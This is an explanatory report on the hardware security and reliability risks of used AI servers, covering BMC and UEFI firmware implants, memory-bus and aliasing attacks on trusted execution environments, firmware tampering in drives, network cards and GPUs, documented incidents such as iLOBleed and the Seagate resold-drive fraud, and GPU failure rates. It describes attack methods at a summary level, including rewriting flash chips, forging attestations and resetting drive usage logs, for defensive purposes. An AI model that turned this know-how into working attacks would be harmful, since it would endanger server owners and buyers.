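Altered BMC firmware is more of a concern if it can reach the main server, where the model weights are. NVIDIA's security team tested whether it could, using BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. According to DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023), the team found the first flaws while analyzing a piece of NVIDIA hardware and presented the work in August 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits, one of which did not require a login. The researchers worked from a copy of the firmware, without access to the source code.

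With control of the BMC, the team used its remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up options, which gave the team a command line in the operating system without a password. Secure Boot, a UEFI feature that blocks unapproved software at start-up, was off on that machine. The team notes that an attacker could have switched it off through the BMC, unless a password protected the UEFI settings.

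The team also found that the BMC could read and write the flash chip that holds the server's UEFI. They used this access to change stored settings and disable Secure Boot, which NVIDIA says it tested and confirmed. In *Breaking BMC The Forgotten Key to the Kingdom*, Tereshkin and Zabrocki ended their demonstration of the attack by placing a firmware implant on the server's flash chip.

These results are more persuasive because NVIDIA sells servers with BMCs and had little reason to exaggerate. They don't show that every BMC can do the same. AMI has patched the flaws, although a used server may still have the old firmware. Moore found that getting from the BMC to the server was the hardest step on the machines he tested, and that some server settings block the BMC from reading main memory directly.

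A used server is harder to clean because its BMC and UEFI can each access the other. If a buyer rewrites only the BMC's firmware, an implant in the UEFI might be able to reinfect it, and vice versa. The buyer should therefore rewrite both before letting either one run.

UEFI firmware has many flaws of its own. Matrosov and Pagani report that, in Binarly's collection of 80,000 UEFI images, 98% of the firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity flaw. They also class about a quarter of the devices they track as end-of-life, because the manufacturer has released no firmware for two years. These figures include laptops and desktops, so the rates for servers may differ. In October 2026, Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) relayed news of a flaw rated 9.5 in start-up firmware that most server vendors use. A machine retired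 before then will not have the fix unless somebody has updated it since.

### Why an update can leave an implant in place

Reinstalling the manufacturer's firmware may not remove an implant from a used server, because the BMC's existing firmware normally carries out the update. An implant in that firmware could discard the new image and report success, or let the update go ahead and then add itself to the new copy. Data Center Knowledge reported in its coverage of the IBM case that malware can fake both the version number and a successful installation, though this is harder to do. At least one implant, found in HPE servers, has done this.

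Eclypsium did not test whether an implant could resist being overwritten. Its test flipped a bit in a comment, a change that any ordinary rewrite would have removed. IBM's remedy would therefore have passed the test, but it might still fail against a real implant if IBM rewrites the chip through the BMC's existing firmware. IBM did not specify in its bulletin how it rewrites the chip.

An attacker may not need to alter the firmware. Many BMCs let an administrator save the settings to a file and restore them later. Moore found a BMC product line that did not check a signature on this file, and used a modified file to make the BMC run his code whenever it started. The method worked on about four generations of the product, and resetting the BMC did not remove the code. Because the firmware is unchanged, a buyer who compared it with the manufacturer's copy would find no difference.

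A technician can avoid relying on the inherited firmware by reading the flash chip with external equipment. With the server unplugged, the technician clips a device called a programmer onto the chip, or removes the chip from the board, and copies its contents. The BMC is not running, so an implant stored on the chip cannot interfere with the copying. The technician can then compare the copy with the manufacturer's image, write a clean image to the chip in the same way, and read it back to confirm that the write succeeded. Comparing the chip's contents directly gives much stronger evidence than checking the version number the server reports. On hardware that supports it, attestation can offer some of the same assurance without opening the case.

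A BMC starts as soon as the server has electricity, even if nobody presses the power button, so a buyer who plugs in a used server to see whether it works has already run whatever was on the BMC's chip. It is safest to read and rewrite the BMC and UEFI chips before connecting the power and network.

External reading has limits too. The technician needs a genuine image from the manufacturer in a form that they can compare with the chip. Settings and logs differ from one server to the next, so the areas that hold them have no reference copy, and it is safest to erase those areas if the server can rebuild them. The method also covers only the chips that the technician reads. A GPU server has firmware in dozens of places, and some small controllers store theirs inside the processor, where a clip cannot reach it.

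Anyone who has had the server open on a bench could have used the same equipment. A flash programmer writes directly to the chip, which bypasses the BMC's signature check. Binarly's test on the board without an active root of trust showed that an attacker at a repair shop or refurbisher would not need a password or a software flaw.

Reading chips by hand is slow, so the buyer of several hundred servers might test only a sample. If one server out of 300 had altered firmware, a random sample of 30 would miss it nine times out of ten. If 15 had altered firmware, the same sample would miss all of them about one time in five. Sampling works well when a seller's entire stock has the same altered firmware, but it is likely to miss a single machine that somebody has targeted.

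## Experiments on memory, processors, drives and GPUs

A buyer who has rewritten a server's BMC and UEFI firmware can undo that work by installing a used part that somebody has altered. Refurbishers often build servers from harvested parts, so the problem affects complete machines as well as spares. Researchers have attacked memory and processors in recent server models. Research on drives and network cards is mostly older, and little public research covers the firmware of the latest GPUs.

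### Memory modules that report a false size

At start-up, the UEFI relies on a configuration chip in each memory module, the serial presence detect (SPD) chip, for the module's size. If somebody writes false values to this chip, they stay there when the module moves to another server.

In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) made memory modules report more capacity than they had. If a 32-gigabyte module reports 64 gigabytes, the server assigns addresses to the 32 gigabytes that don't exist, and requests to those addresses reach memory that already has other addresses. Each location then has two addresses, called aliases. If the processor blocks access through one, an attacker may still reach the memory through the other.

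The researchers used aliases to break SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE) for virtual machines. A TEE encrypts a customer's data in memory and is supposed to protect it even from the company that runs the server. With about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module, the team could forge attestation reports, so a customer could receive a valid report for a virtual machine that somebody had altered. *Rogue Memory*, a guide to the research, explains that the attack affects both DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of server memory. The attack did not work on Intel's current server TEEs, because their firmware already checked for aliases at start-up.

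AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected, and gives firmware updates that add a similar search. AMD also recommends memory modules with a locked configuration chip. The lock stops software from changing the chip, but not someone with physical access to the module. Even on older DDR3 modules, which allow a permanent lock, an attacker can remove or swap the chip.

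Some attacks don't require physical access. In *Download More RAM*, Collins, Chothia and colleagues (2026) rewrote the chips from software and used the aliases to bypass the strongest defenses in Windows. Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sold at least one product line with unprotected chips, according to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026). That survey covered consumer modules, so it shows little about the memory in AI servers. But it does show that a former user with administrator rights could alter a badly protected module without opening the machine.

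To exploit an altered module, an attacker also needs privileged software on the new server that keeps other programs away from the overlapping addresses. Without it, an ordinary operating system would store different data at two addresses that share the same memory. Each write would destroy other data, and the server would probably crash or corrupt files soon after the buyer started using it. A UEFI implant could keep other programs away, but it would already have extensive control of the machine. BadRAM therefore adds little risk for a laboratory that runs its own servers without a TEE. It matters more to a laboratory that rents protected virtual machines from a small cloud company and relies on the TEE to keep that company out.

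At little cost, the buyer can compare each module's reported size with the manufacturer's specification for that part number and run a memory test that fills the entire reported capacity before reading it back. If two addresses share a location, the second write overwrites the first and the test should fail.

### Devices between the memory and the processor

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. One of them, Battering RAM, came from the group behind BadRAM. Its interposer creates aliases after the server's start-up search for them has finished, so the attack worked on machines with the new fixes. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts the cost at under 50 euros.

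The other two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, involve only watching data as it passes between memory and processor. The data is encrypted, but current server TEEs encrypt the same value at the same address identically each time, as long as the key is unchanged. An observer who learns a value's encrypted form can therefore recognize it when it next appears at that address. Intel (2025) explains that the WireTap researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the originals.

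*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5 with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it available second-hand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. From a single signing operation, the researchers recovered the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestation keys. The machine passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date. With the stolen key, they could sign false reports for SGX, which protects individual programs, and for TDX, which protects virtual machines.

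| Study | Hardware attacked | Did it extract an attestation key? | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD EPYC with DDR4 or DDR5 | No, but it forged attestation reports | False values in the module's configuration chip |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Yes, on Intel; on AMD it bypassed attestation | The interposer, unless the attacker removes it |
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | Yes | Nothing, once the attacker removes the interposer |
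| TEE.fail | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC with DDR5 | Yes, on Intel | Nothing, once the attacker removes the interposer |

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail recovered the signing keys of a program running inside a protected virtual machine, a weaker result than taking the processor's own attestation key. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running GPU workloads with no protection. They presented an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from the GPU.

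A buyer could find an interposer by removing the memory modules and looking in the slots. If an earlier owner used one to extract a key and then removed it, the buyer can't tell by inspection, because nothing in the server has changed. With that key, the former owner could produce attestations that appear to come from the buyer's processor.

Neither Intel nor AMD intends to fix this vulnerability in current hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of Intel's protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions). *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued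 it partly because it was slow.

The manufacturers' position makes sense when a large cloud company guards its own data centers. It is less reassuring for second-hand hardware, because the attacker might be a former owner who had unsupervised access to the server for years. Some operators now accept attestations only from processors in approved locations. This helps protect against tampering at the current location, but not if somebody extracted the processor's key before it arrived there.

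### A processor's secret, taken by software

An attacker can extract a key from one generation of AMD processor without opening the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked an EPYC 7413, a third-generation (Milan) model. They needed full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that holds the UEFI image, both of which a former owner would have had. They rewrote the chip through the BMC.

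AMD's design is supposed to limit the damage from old firmware. Each processor contains a secret number, the root seed, and its start-up code hashes the seed many times to make a key for the installed firmware version, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Old firmware therefore cannot calculate a newer version's key, since nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash. But anyone with the root seed can calculate the key for every version.

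Shen and Qin loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and used it to run their own code on the small security processor inside the chip. They then found that AMD had protected the security fuses against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the root seed in two ways. In the first, they worked out the seed bit by bit. In the second, they burned their own public key into the processor, which then accepted malicious firmware with a higher version number.

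The second method makes a permanent change, because fuses can't be reset. But the processor still has to load the malicious firmware from somewhere, normally the flash chip on the board, so moving the processor to a clean board would leave that firmware behind. The extracted seed is harder to deal with, because even if the buyer installs the latest firmware and gets a valid report saying so, a former owner with the seed can forge the same report.

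The researchers tested one processor model and published their code. Their results don't show that the method works on later EPYC generations. But a used Milan processor's attestation is weak evidence unless the buyer trusts everyone who has controlled the machine.

### Processors tied to one manufacturer

Fuses can also protect a buyer, as in AMD's Platform Secure Boot. According to the AMD statement in ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, processors leave AMD's factory unlocked. When one first runs in a board with the feature enabled, it permanently sets fuses that bind it to the server maker's signing key. After that, it works only in boards whose firmware is signed with the same key.

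Locking a processor improves security because the processor should not start altered UEFI firmware, even if somebody writes it to the flash chip with a programmer. An attacker would need the server maker's private key or a flaw in the check. Dell told ServeTheHome that it had enabled the feature because attacks on firmware were becoming more sophisticated, and that it "wanted to err on the side of security."

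A reader of ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* pointed out a gap in the check. The board accepts a new, unlocked processor as well as one locked to its maker. Someone who alters the firmware could therefore also install an unlocked processor, and the server would presumably start. The feature also covers only the path from the processor through the UEFI to the operating system, so an implant in the BMC needs a different defense.

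Resellers object that the lock destroys much of the value of a working processor. Recyclers often sell the processors from large cloud companies' servers separately, because the complete machines don't suit ordinary data centers. ServeTheHome also suggests that a manufacturer could supply several cloud companies with the same motherboard but sign each customer's firmware with a different key. Boards that look identical might then need processors locked to different keys.

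Looking at the chip doesn't show whether the fuses are set, and sellers rarely record which board it came from. A refurbisher that tests processors on the wrong board could lock every unlocked one it checks. ServeTheHome discovered the lock in 2018, when an EPYC 7251 it had tried in a Dell server no longer worked in its other test systems.

Dell replied that moving processors to other brands was a rare way to dispose of old equipment. That may be true of its ordinary customers, but large cloud companies harvest parts on purpose. Dell and Lenovo confirmed that they lock processors. HPE first said that it did too, then corrected itself, saying that it builds its root of trust into the BMC chip and leaves the processor unlocked. HPE's approach shows that a manufacturer can check firmware in hardware without locking the processor, which is the most resalable part.

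The lock is mostly an advantage for a complete server that still has its original processors and board. A buyer of loose EPYC processors should ask for the make and model of the server each one came from, and for the right to return any that won't start.

### Drives and network cards

A drive has its own processor and firmware, and everything the server stores passes through them. In 2013 Jonas Zaddach and colleagues altered the firmware of an ordinary hard drive so that it replaced chosen blocks of data as the server wrote them. The change slowed the drive by less than 1%. The team also showed that a remote attacker could exchange commands and data with the drive through a web server that used it for storage.

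Like other firmware, the altered code survives erasure, and the drive itself reports whether the erasure worked. The experiment proves that the attack is possible on one older hard drive, but AI servers mostly use solid-state drives, and newer data-center models commonly check firmware signatures. Replacing the drive that holds the operating system is still a sensible precaution, because a new one costs very little compared with eight GPUs.

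In 2010 Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez of the French cybersecurity agency ran their own code on a Broadcom network card by sending it network traffic, then used the card's direct access to main memory to take over the computer. Around the same time, Guillaume Delugré wrote replacement firmware for a card from the same family. Modern servers can restrict which parts of memory a card can reach, if the administrator turns that protection on.

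Newer cards often check signatures, but the buyer may not be able to tell from the product name whether a particular card does. NVIDIA sold its ConnectX-6 Dx network card in versions with and without secure boot, so the buyer needs the exact part number. If a card contains a full operating system, the buyer has to reinstall that system as well as the card's firmware.

Some expansion cards also hold code that the main processor runs at start-up. In 2014 Trammell Hudson used such code to attack Apple laptops. When a laptop started with his altered network adapter attached, code on the adapter replaced part of the laptop's start-up firmware, and the change remained after he unplugged the adapter. This is the clearest demonstration that an accessory can infect a clean computer, though it was on a laptop rather than a server, and Apple later fixed the flaw. On a server, Secure Boot should block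 unsigned code of this kind.

### GPUs

Owners of older consumer graphics cards routinely altered the firmware. On many GeForce cards up to about 2015, they could edit the file that set clock speeds and power limits, then load it with freely available tools. Dishonest sellers used similar methods to make an old card identify itself as a newer model. NVIDIA then tightened its checks on firmware signatures. In 2023, hobbyists released tools that bypassed these checks on GeForce cards up to the RTX 20 series (2018). On later consumer cards, the tools could load signed firmware meant for a different model, but not edited firmware.

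Data-center GPUs have stronger protection. NVIDIA's product descriptions for the A100 and H100 list a root of trust, signed firmware updates and protection against returning to older versions. An attacker who writes directly to the flash chip bypasses any check in the update tool, but a check in the GPU itself still applies at the next start. Protection against older versions also blocks the method the researchers used on the Milan processor, where they loaded older firmware with a known flaw.

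As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a lasting change to the firmware of an A100, H100 or later data-center GPU. This is mildly reassuring, but the cards are expensive and their firmware is closed, so few independent researchers have been able to try. More may try as used cards get cheaper.

The board that carries the GPUs may be an easier target than the chips. In 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the controller on its eight-GPU boards for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Somebody with administrator rights on the server's BMC could gain administrator rights on the controller, and NVIDIA listed code execution and data tampering among the possible results. The disclosure does not show that altered code would survive a firmware update. But a buyer who checks only the GPUs would miss this controller. Buyers should update its firmware and compare the version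 with NVIDIA's current release before using the server.

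## Incidents: implants found in machines, and used drives sold as new

In the known incidents, attackers have put implants in firmware and sellers have passed off worn drives as new. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a case of an AI company buying a used server and finding an implant that a former owner deliberately left in it. The table grades four cases by how strongly the evidence links them to resale.

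| Case | Hardware | Tie to resale |
|---|---|---|
| CosmicStrand, an implant in UEFI firmware | Consumer desktop boards | Possible but unconfirmed, for one victim |
| iLOBleed, an implant in BMC firmware | HPE servers | None reported |
| CVE-2024-54085, a BMC flaw that attackers have exploited | Servers with AMI's BMC firmware | None reported |
| Used Seagate drives sold as new | Mostly data-center hard drives | Certain, because the resale was the fraud |

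### CosmicStrand

The Russian security company Kaspersky found the CosmicStrand implant in the UEFI firmware of motherboards from Gigabyte and ASUS. All the infected boards used Intel's H81 chipset, a part for inexpensive desktop computers. *CosmicStrand*, published in 2022 on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how the implant works.

The attackers had altered a UEFI driver that helps start older operating systems. Each time the computer started, this driver changed the Windows boot manager in memory, just before it ran. The changed boot manager then altered the Windows loader, which altered the kernel. Code in the kernel waited ten minutes, tested the internet connection and requested more malicious code from a remote server. Because the altered driver was in the firmware, it survived reinstalling Windows or replacing the drive, and it changed the new copy of Windows at the next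 start.

Kaspersky identified victims in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia. All of them seemed to be private individuals using its free antivirus program, and Kaspersky could not connect them to any organization or industry. It never captured the code that the remote server sent, so the purpose of the attack is unclear. On one infected machine, it found a program that created a new administrator account, and it believes this program was part of the same attack.

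Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, described an early version in 2017 and reported that a buyer might have received an infected board from a second-hand reseller. Kaspersky could not confirm this or establish how any of the machines became infected. The changes to the firmware looked automated, which suggests that the attackers first copied the firmware from each computer. They could have done that through malware already on the machine or through physical access.

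Even if Qihoo's victim bought the board second-hand, the reseller may have known nothing about the implant. The attackers may have infected a former owner's computer, and the implant would have stayed in the board when that owner sold it. A buyer can inherit an implant this way without being anyone's target. Such an implant may do little, though. According to the internet address records that Kaspersky consulted, CosmicStrand's two control servers were reachable only in late 2016 and the first half of 2017, and again between March and July 2020. An implant in a board resold in 2018 would probably have had nothing to download, although the records could have missed the servers coming back online briefly.

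A second-hand computer shop owner who buys many motherboards from China asked Kaspersky in a comment how to check them. Kaspersky replied that the attacks seemed very targeted, but still recommended loading the official firmware onto every board.

### iLOBleed

Installing official firmware in the ordinary way would not have removed iLOBleed, an implant that hid in iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), HPE's name for the BMC in its servers. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported it on December 28, 2021, after investigating several attacks since 2020, according to The Record. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that the attackers used it against organizations in Iran and that Amnpardaz gave no other information about the victims.

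When an administrator tried to install new iLO firmware, the implant blocked the installation but displayed the normal messages, wrote the normal log entries and showed the new version number. Amnpardaz noticed that the implant still showed the old iLO login page, which HPE had since redesigned. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* shows an infected server that reported version 2.55 but had the login page from version 2.30. The attackers could correct this in a later version of the implant, so a modern login page does not prove that the firmware is clean.

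The attackers used iLOBleed to wipe servers' disks. Because the implant survived a reinstallation, it could wipe the disks again after the administrator had restored the server. The attackers could have installed it through iLO's own network port or, with administrator rights, from the server's operating system, so unplugging the iLO network cable would not have kept it out.

HPE and Amnpardaz gave customers different impressions of how serious the problem was. HPE (2022) said it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 and that only the fourth generation of iLO was affected. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a discussion on HPE's customer forum, an Amnpardaz employee warned that installing the fix did not make a server safe. If the implant was already there, the update would only appear to succeed. On a clean server, an attacker could downgrade the firmware, install the implant,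 and then make the server look up to date again. HPE's Gen10 servers had a setting to block firmware downgrades, but it was off by default.

HPE's point about the flaw and Amnpardaz's point about infected machines were both correct, but Amnpardaz's matters more for a used server. A seller could update an infected server, see the new version number and tell the buyer in good faith that the firmware was current.

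The case proves that attackers have used a false firmware update outside the laboratory, but neither Amnpardaz nor HPE connected any infection to a second-hand purchase. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, though HPE accepted the report as genuine, and in January 2022 Amnpardaz released a free scanner that others could use to look for the implant.

### CVE-2024-54085

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware. The BMC accepts some requests from its own server without a password. An attacker elsewhere on the network could change a header in a web request so that it appeared to come from that server, and gain full administrator rights.

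Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On June 25, CISA (2025) added it to a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, citing "evidence of active exploitation." It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had to act by July 16, according to the flaw's entry in the US government's database of security flaws (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*).

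CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, or describe what the attackers did. Eclypsium's researchers warned, in an email quoted in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, that attackers could combine several BMC flaws to put malicious code into the firmware, but nobody has published evidence that this happened. CISA's listing is good evidence that attackers exploited this flaw, but not that they left implants, and the attacks have no known connection to resale.

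A used server could have been compromised before its owner retired it. In 2026, Moore found 83,659 BMCs reachable from the public internet. In an earlier search limited to HPE's controllers, Eclypsium found 7,799, of which 44 showed obvious signs of ransomware on their login pages. An intruder might leave an implant in a server's firmware, and the owner might later sell the server without knowing. This is less likely with a server from a large cloud company, which would normally keep its BMCs on a private network, than with one from a small hosting company, but a buyer may not know which kind of company first owned the machine.

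CISA's catalog is also slow to reflect attacks on BMCs. Moore notes that the US government issued its first alert about BMCs in July 2013, twelve years before a BMC flaw first appeared in the catalog, and that attackers used BMCs to gain access in JungleSec ransomware attacks in 2018. A flaw that isn't in the catalog may still be dangerous.

### Used Seagate drives sold as new

In January 2025 the German technology site heise online reported that retailers had sold used Seagate hard drives as new. Most came from Exos, Seagate's line for servers and data centers. Somebody had reset the drives' ordinary usage log, SMART, to show no earlier use. Seagate confirmed that this was possible, according to heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*.

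The fraud came to light because Seagate's server drives keep a second log, called FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics). Readers who checked it found between 15,000 and 50,000 hours of use, with an average of more than 25,000, as heise online's *Hard disk fraud* reports. That average is nearly three years of continuous running. A commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Fraudulent hard drive scandal deepens at Seagate* posted figures for two drives bought in December 2024:

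| | Ordinary log (SMART) | Second log (FARM) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drive | 1,677 hours | 25,958 hours | 24,281 hours |
| Second drive | 1,462 hours | 25,840 hours | 24,378 hours |

The ordinary log roughly matches the two months since the purchase, so the difference is the time each drive had run before somebody reset it. The two differences are less than 100 hours apart, which suggests the drives spent those years in the same installation.

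Within weeks, more than 250 readers had emailed heise online about such drives. Most were in German-speaking countries, but others wrote from the United States, Australia, Thailand and Japan. These readers knew about the story and checked their drives, so their reports don't show what share of drives on sale were used. Organizations were affected too. Nowack and Kreß (2025) warned colleagues in *Vorsicht bei Seagate Server-Festplatten* that all sixteen 16-terabyte drives their physics institute at RWTH Aachen University had bought from a local dealer had already run for about three years.

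The drives reached customers through well-known retailers. One of them, Alternate, told heise online that it had bought them as new from established German suppliers, who said they hadn't known the drives were used either. Every retailer that answered the site's questions had stopped selling the affected drives, and most offered refunds or replacements (heise online, *Fraud with Seagate hard disks*). Buying from a reputable seller therefore does more to ensure a refund than to ensure that the part is new.

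#### Where the drives came from

Heise online suspected that the drives came from companies that had used them to earn Chia, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for providing storage space. Chia had become unprofitable, and its network shrank from about 34 exabytes in the summer of 2024 to about 19 in early 2025. That 15-exabyte drop equals the capacity of roughly a million 16-terabyte drives. From Seagate's share of the hard-drive market, heise online estimated that more than 400,000 of these drives could be Seagate's. The estimate covers used drives that could have left the Chia network, and nobody knows how many of them were sold in the fraud. In one case, Seagate told a buyer that it had originally sold the drive to a Chinese company.

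A Seagate representative later gave a different account to the British publication Blocks & Files, saying that most of the drives came from a cloud provider or from manufacturers that build Seagate's drives into their own systems. Seagate then clarified that it did not suspect those manufacturers of fraud, since they had only sold their old drives legally on the used market. This account and the earlier one may be true of different batches. If Seagate is right about the cloud provider, some of the drives came through the same trade that supplies used AI servers.

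#### The second log

Sellers then learned to falsify the FARM log too. On some 20-terabyte Exos drives, the total running hours in FARM now matched the false figure in the ordinary log. Seagate explained that FARM collects its data from several internal logs, so clearing one of them changes what FARM reports. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* found that the running hours of the individual read/write heads still showed that the drives had been used. Buyers could also recognise a counterfeit label by its code. The code on a genuine label opens Seagate's warranty page with the serial number already filled in, while buyers with counterfeit labels had to type the number themselves.

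Some sellers also relabeled IronWolf drives, which Seagate makes for small storage systems, as the more expensive Exos. A few sold drives with nothing inside the case.

#### The raid and Seagate's new rules

Seagate denied selling the drives to the retailers and advised resellers to buy only from its authorized distributors. It also hired outside investigators to buy suspicious drives. In May 2025 its security staff joined Malaysian officials in a raid on a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur, where six men were resetting, cleaning, relabeling and repackaging used drives. The officials seized almost 700 Seagate drives and also found some from Western Digital and Toshiba. According to heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*, the workshop sold its drives on two large Southeast Asian shopping sites and took in thousands of dollars a month.

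Seagate found the workshop because a sales manager noticed that the drives were too cheap. New drives, unlike used A100s, have a familiar retail price for comparison.

After the raid, Seagate began requiring its official partners to buy its drives only from authorized distributors. The rule makes it harder for used drives to enter the official channel, but it does not bind other resellers. Later in 2025 the retailer Proshop delivered two drives with almost 20,000 hours of use. Proshop told heise online that it now bought only from official distributors, but that its automated purchasing system had apparently let through ten drives from another supplier. A laboratory with a strict purchasing policy could make the same mistake if its software reorders spare parts from whoever has them in stock.

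The fraud continued in 2026, after the raid and the publicity, with cheaper consumer products. The data-recovery company Attingo bought external drives for spare parts and found used drives inside the new cases, including a Samsung drive from 2009. According to heise online's *No end in sight*, some still held remnants of earlier owners' data.

### Why nobody has reported an implant sold to an AI buyer

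Deliberate implants in resold AI servers are probably rare. A dishonest seller profits as soon as somebody buys a used drive as new, but an implant is useless to an attacker unless it survives refurbishment, ends up in a valuable machine and can send data out. The attacker also has little control over who buys the server, because it often passes through brokers and auctions. Somebody who wanted one laboratory's weights would have to alter many machines or become that laboratory's supplier, and breaking in over a network will usually be easier. The trade in used GPU servers is also young, which has limited the opportunities so far.

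But few buyers would notice an implant. InfoQ (2026) points out that antivirus programs and similar tools run above the BMC, and that many organizations leave BMC firmware to hardware staff rather than security teams. The iLOBleed attackers drew attention by wiping disks, but an implant that quietly copied weights would cause no such disruption. CosmicStrand was in use by the end of 2016, and Kaspersky did not publish its analysis of the newer version until 2022. A company that did find an implant might also keep it private, especially if the server had held customer data.

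The drive fraud shows that detection depends heavily on a second record. Investigators found Western Digital and Toshiba drives in the Malaysian workshop, but the complaints had been overwhelmingly about Seagate drives. The other two makers' drives have no equivalent of Seagate's FARM log, so their buyers were much less likely to discover the fraud. A server's BMC usually has no second record either, unless the buyer reads its flash chip with external equipment or the hardware supports attestation.

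Security companies have a strong reason to publicize an implant that came with a used AI server, because it would help them sell scanners. Eclypsium has warned for years about firmware that passes from one customer to the next, and Moore lists a second-hand riser (a board that connects expansion cards) among the parts from which someone could attack a BMC. Neither has presented a case involving an AI buyer. This is some evidence that such implants are rare, though security companies can find them only in machines they are allowed to examine.

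The lack of reports means more if buyers have checked many machines. Suppose companies had bought 10,000 used AI servers and examined the firmware of a random 1% with a method that never misses an implant. If 1,000 of the servers had implants, somebody would almost certainly have found one. If only 20 did, there would be about an 82% chance that nobody had. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a widespread problem, provided that anyone who found an implant would report it publicly, but weak evidence against a few targeted attacks. Nobody has published the share of used servers that buyers check, and if it is well below 1%, even a widespread problem could have gone unnoticed.

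## Measurements of wear, failure and wrong results in large fleets

Nobody appears to have published failure rates for A100s or H100s under a second owner. The closest evidence is fault logs from supercomputers and AI clusters that were still with their first owners. In these logs, GPUs do not clearly fail more often as they age, at least in their first two and a half years. A few bad GPUs cause a large share of the errors, so a buyer's results may depend more on which GPUs the first owner chose to sell than on the GPUs' age.

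### How often GPUs fail

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The operators replaced four of the A100s and two of the H100s.

Other operators count interruptions, which are events that stop a training run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip. It also cites Meta's older figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days for its Llama 3 model. The table converts all these figures to yearly rates.

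| Source | GPUs | What it counts | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | GPUs replaced | 0.4 |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | Interruptions from any cause | 10, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Llama 3 (older figure) | Up to 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from any cause | 17 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 B200s | Failures of any kind | 22 |

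The rates differ so much mainly because a GPU that stops a job often works again after a restart. Interruptions also include software bugs and network faults. The replacement rate is more useful for budgeting spare parts, and the interruption rate for planning a training schedule. Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, so GPUs in constant training may wear out faster.

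*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher figures from two IBM clusters, where 2–5% of the hardware failed each month and many failures needed repair by the vendor. A second owner without a support contract might not be able to get those repairs.

Different GPU generations have different weak points. On Delta's A100s, Cui and colleagues counted 3,857 errors in a helper processor on the GPU and 1,922 in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server. The H100s had three errors in the helper processor and none in NVLink, but they had uncorrectable memory errors more often. An H100 averaged one per 88,768 hours, or about ten years of continuous use, compared with one per 32 years for an A100. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes instead of 40. Delta's H100s also share a module with an NVIDIA processor, so their error rates may not apply to the usual eight-GPU server.

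Memory was the leading cause at Meta too, with 155 of 678 interruptions. Faulty computation by GPUs had once been the leading cause, but it fell to 50 interruptions after Meta fixed specific faults and aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Meta also traced a growing number of drive failures to a firmware bug that made drives read-only. A used server would have such a bug if its drives still ran the old firmware.

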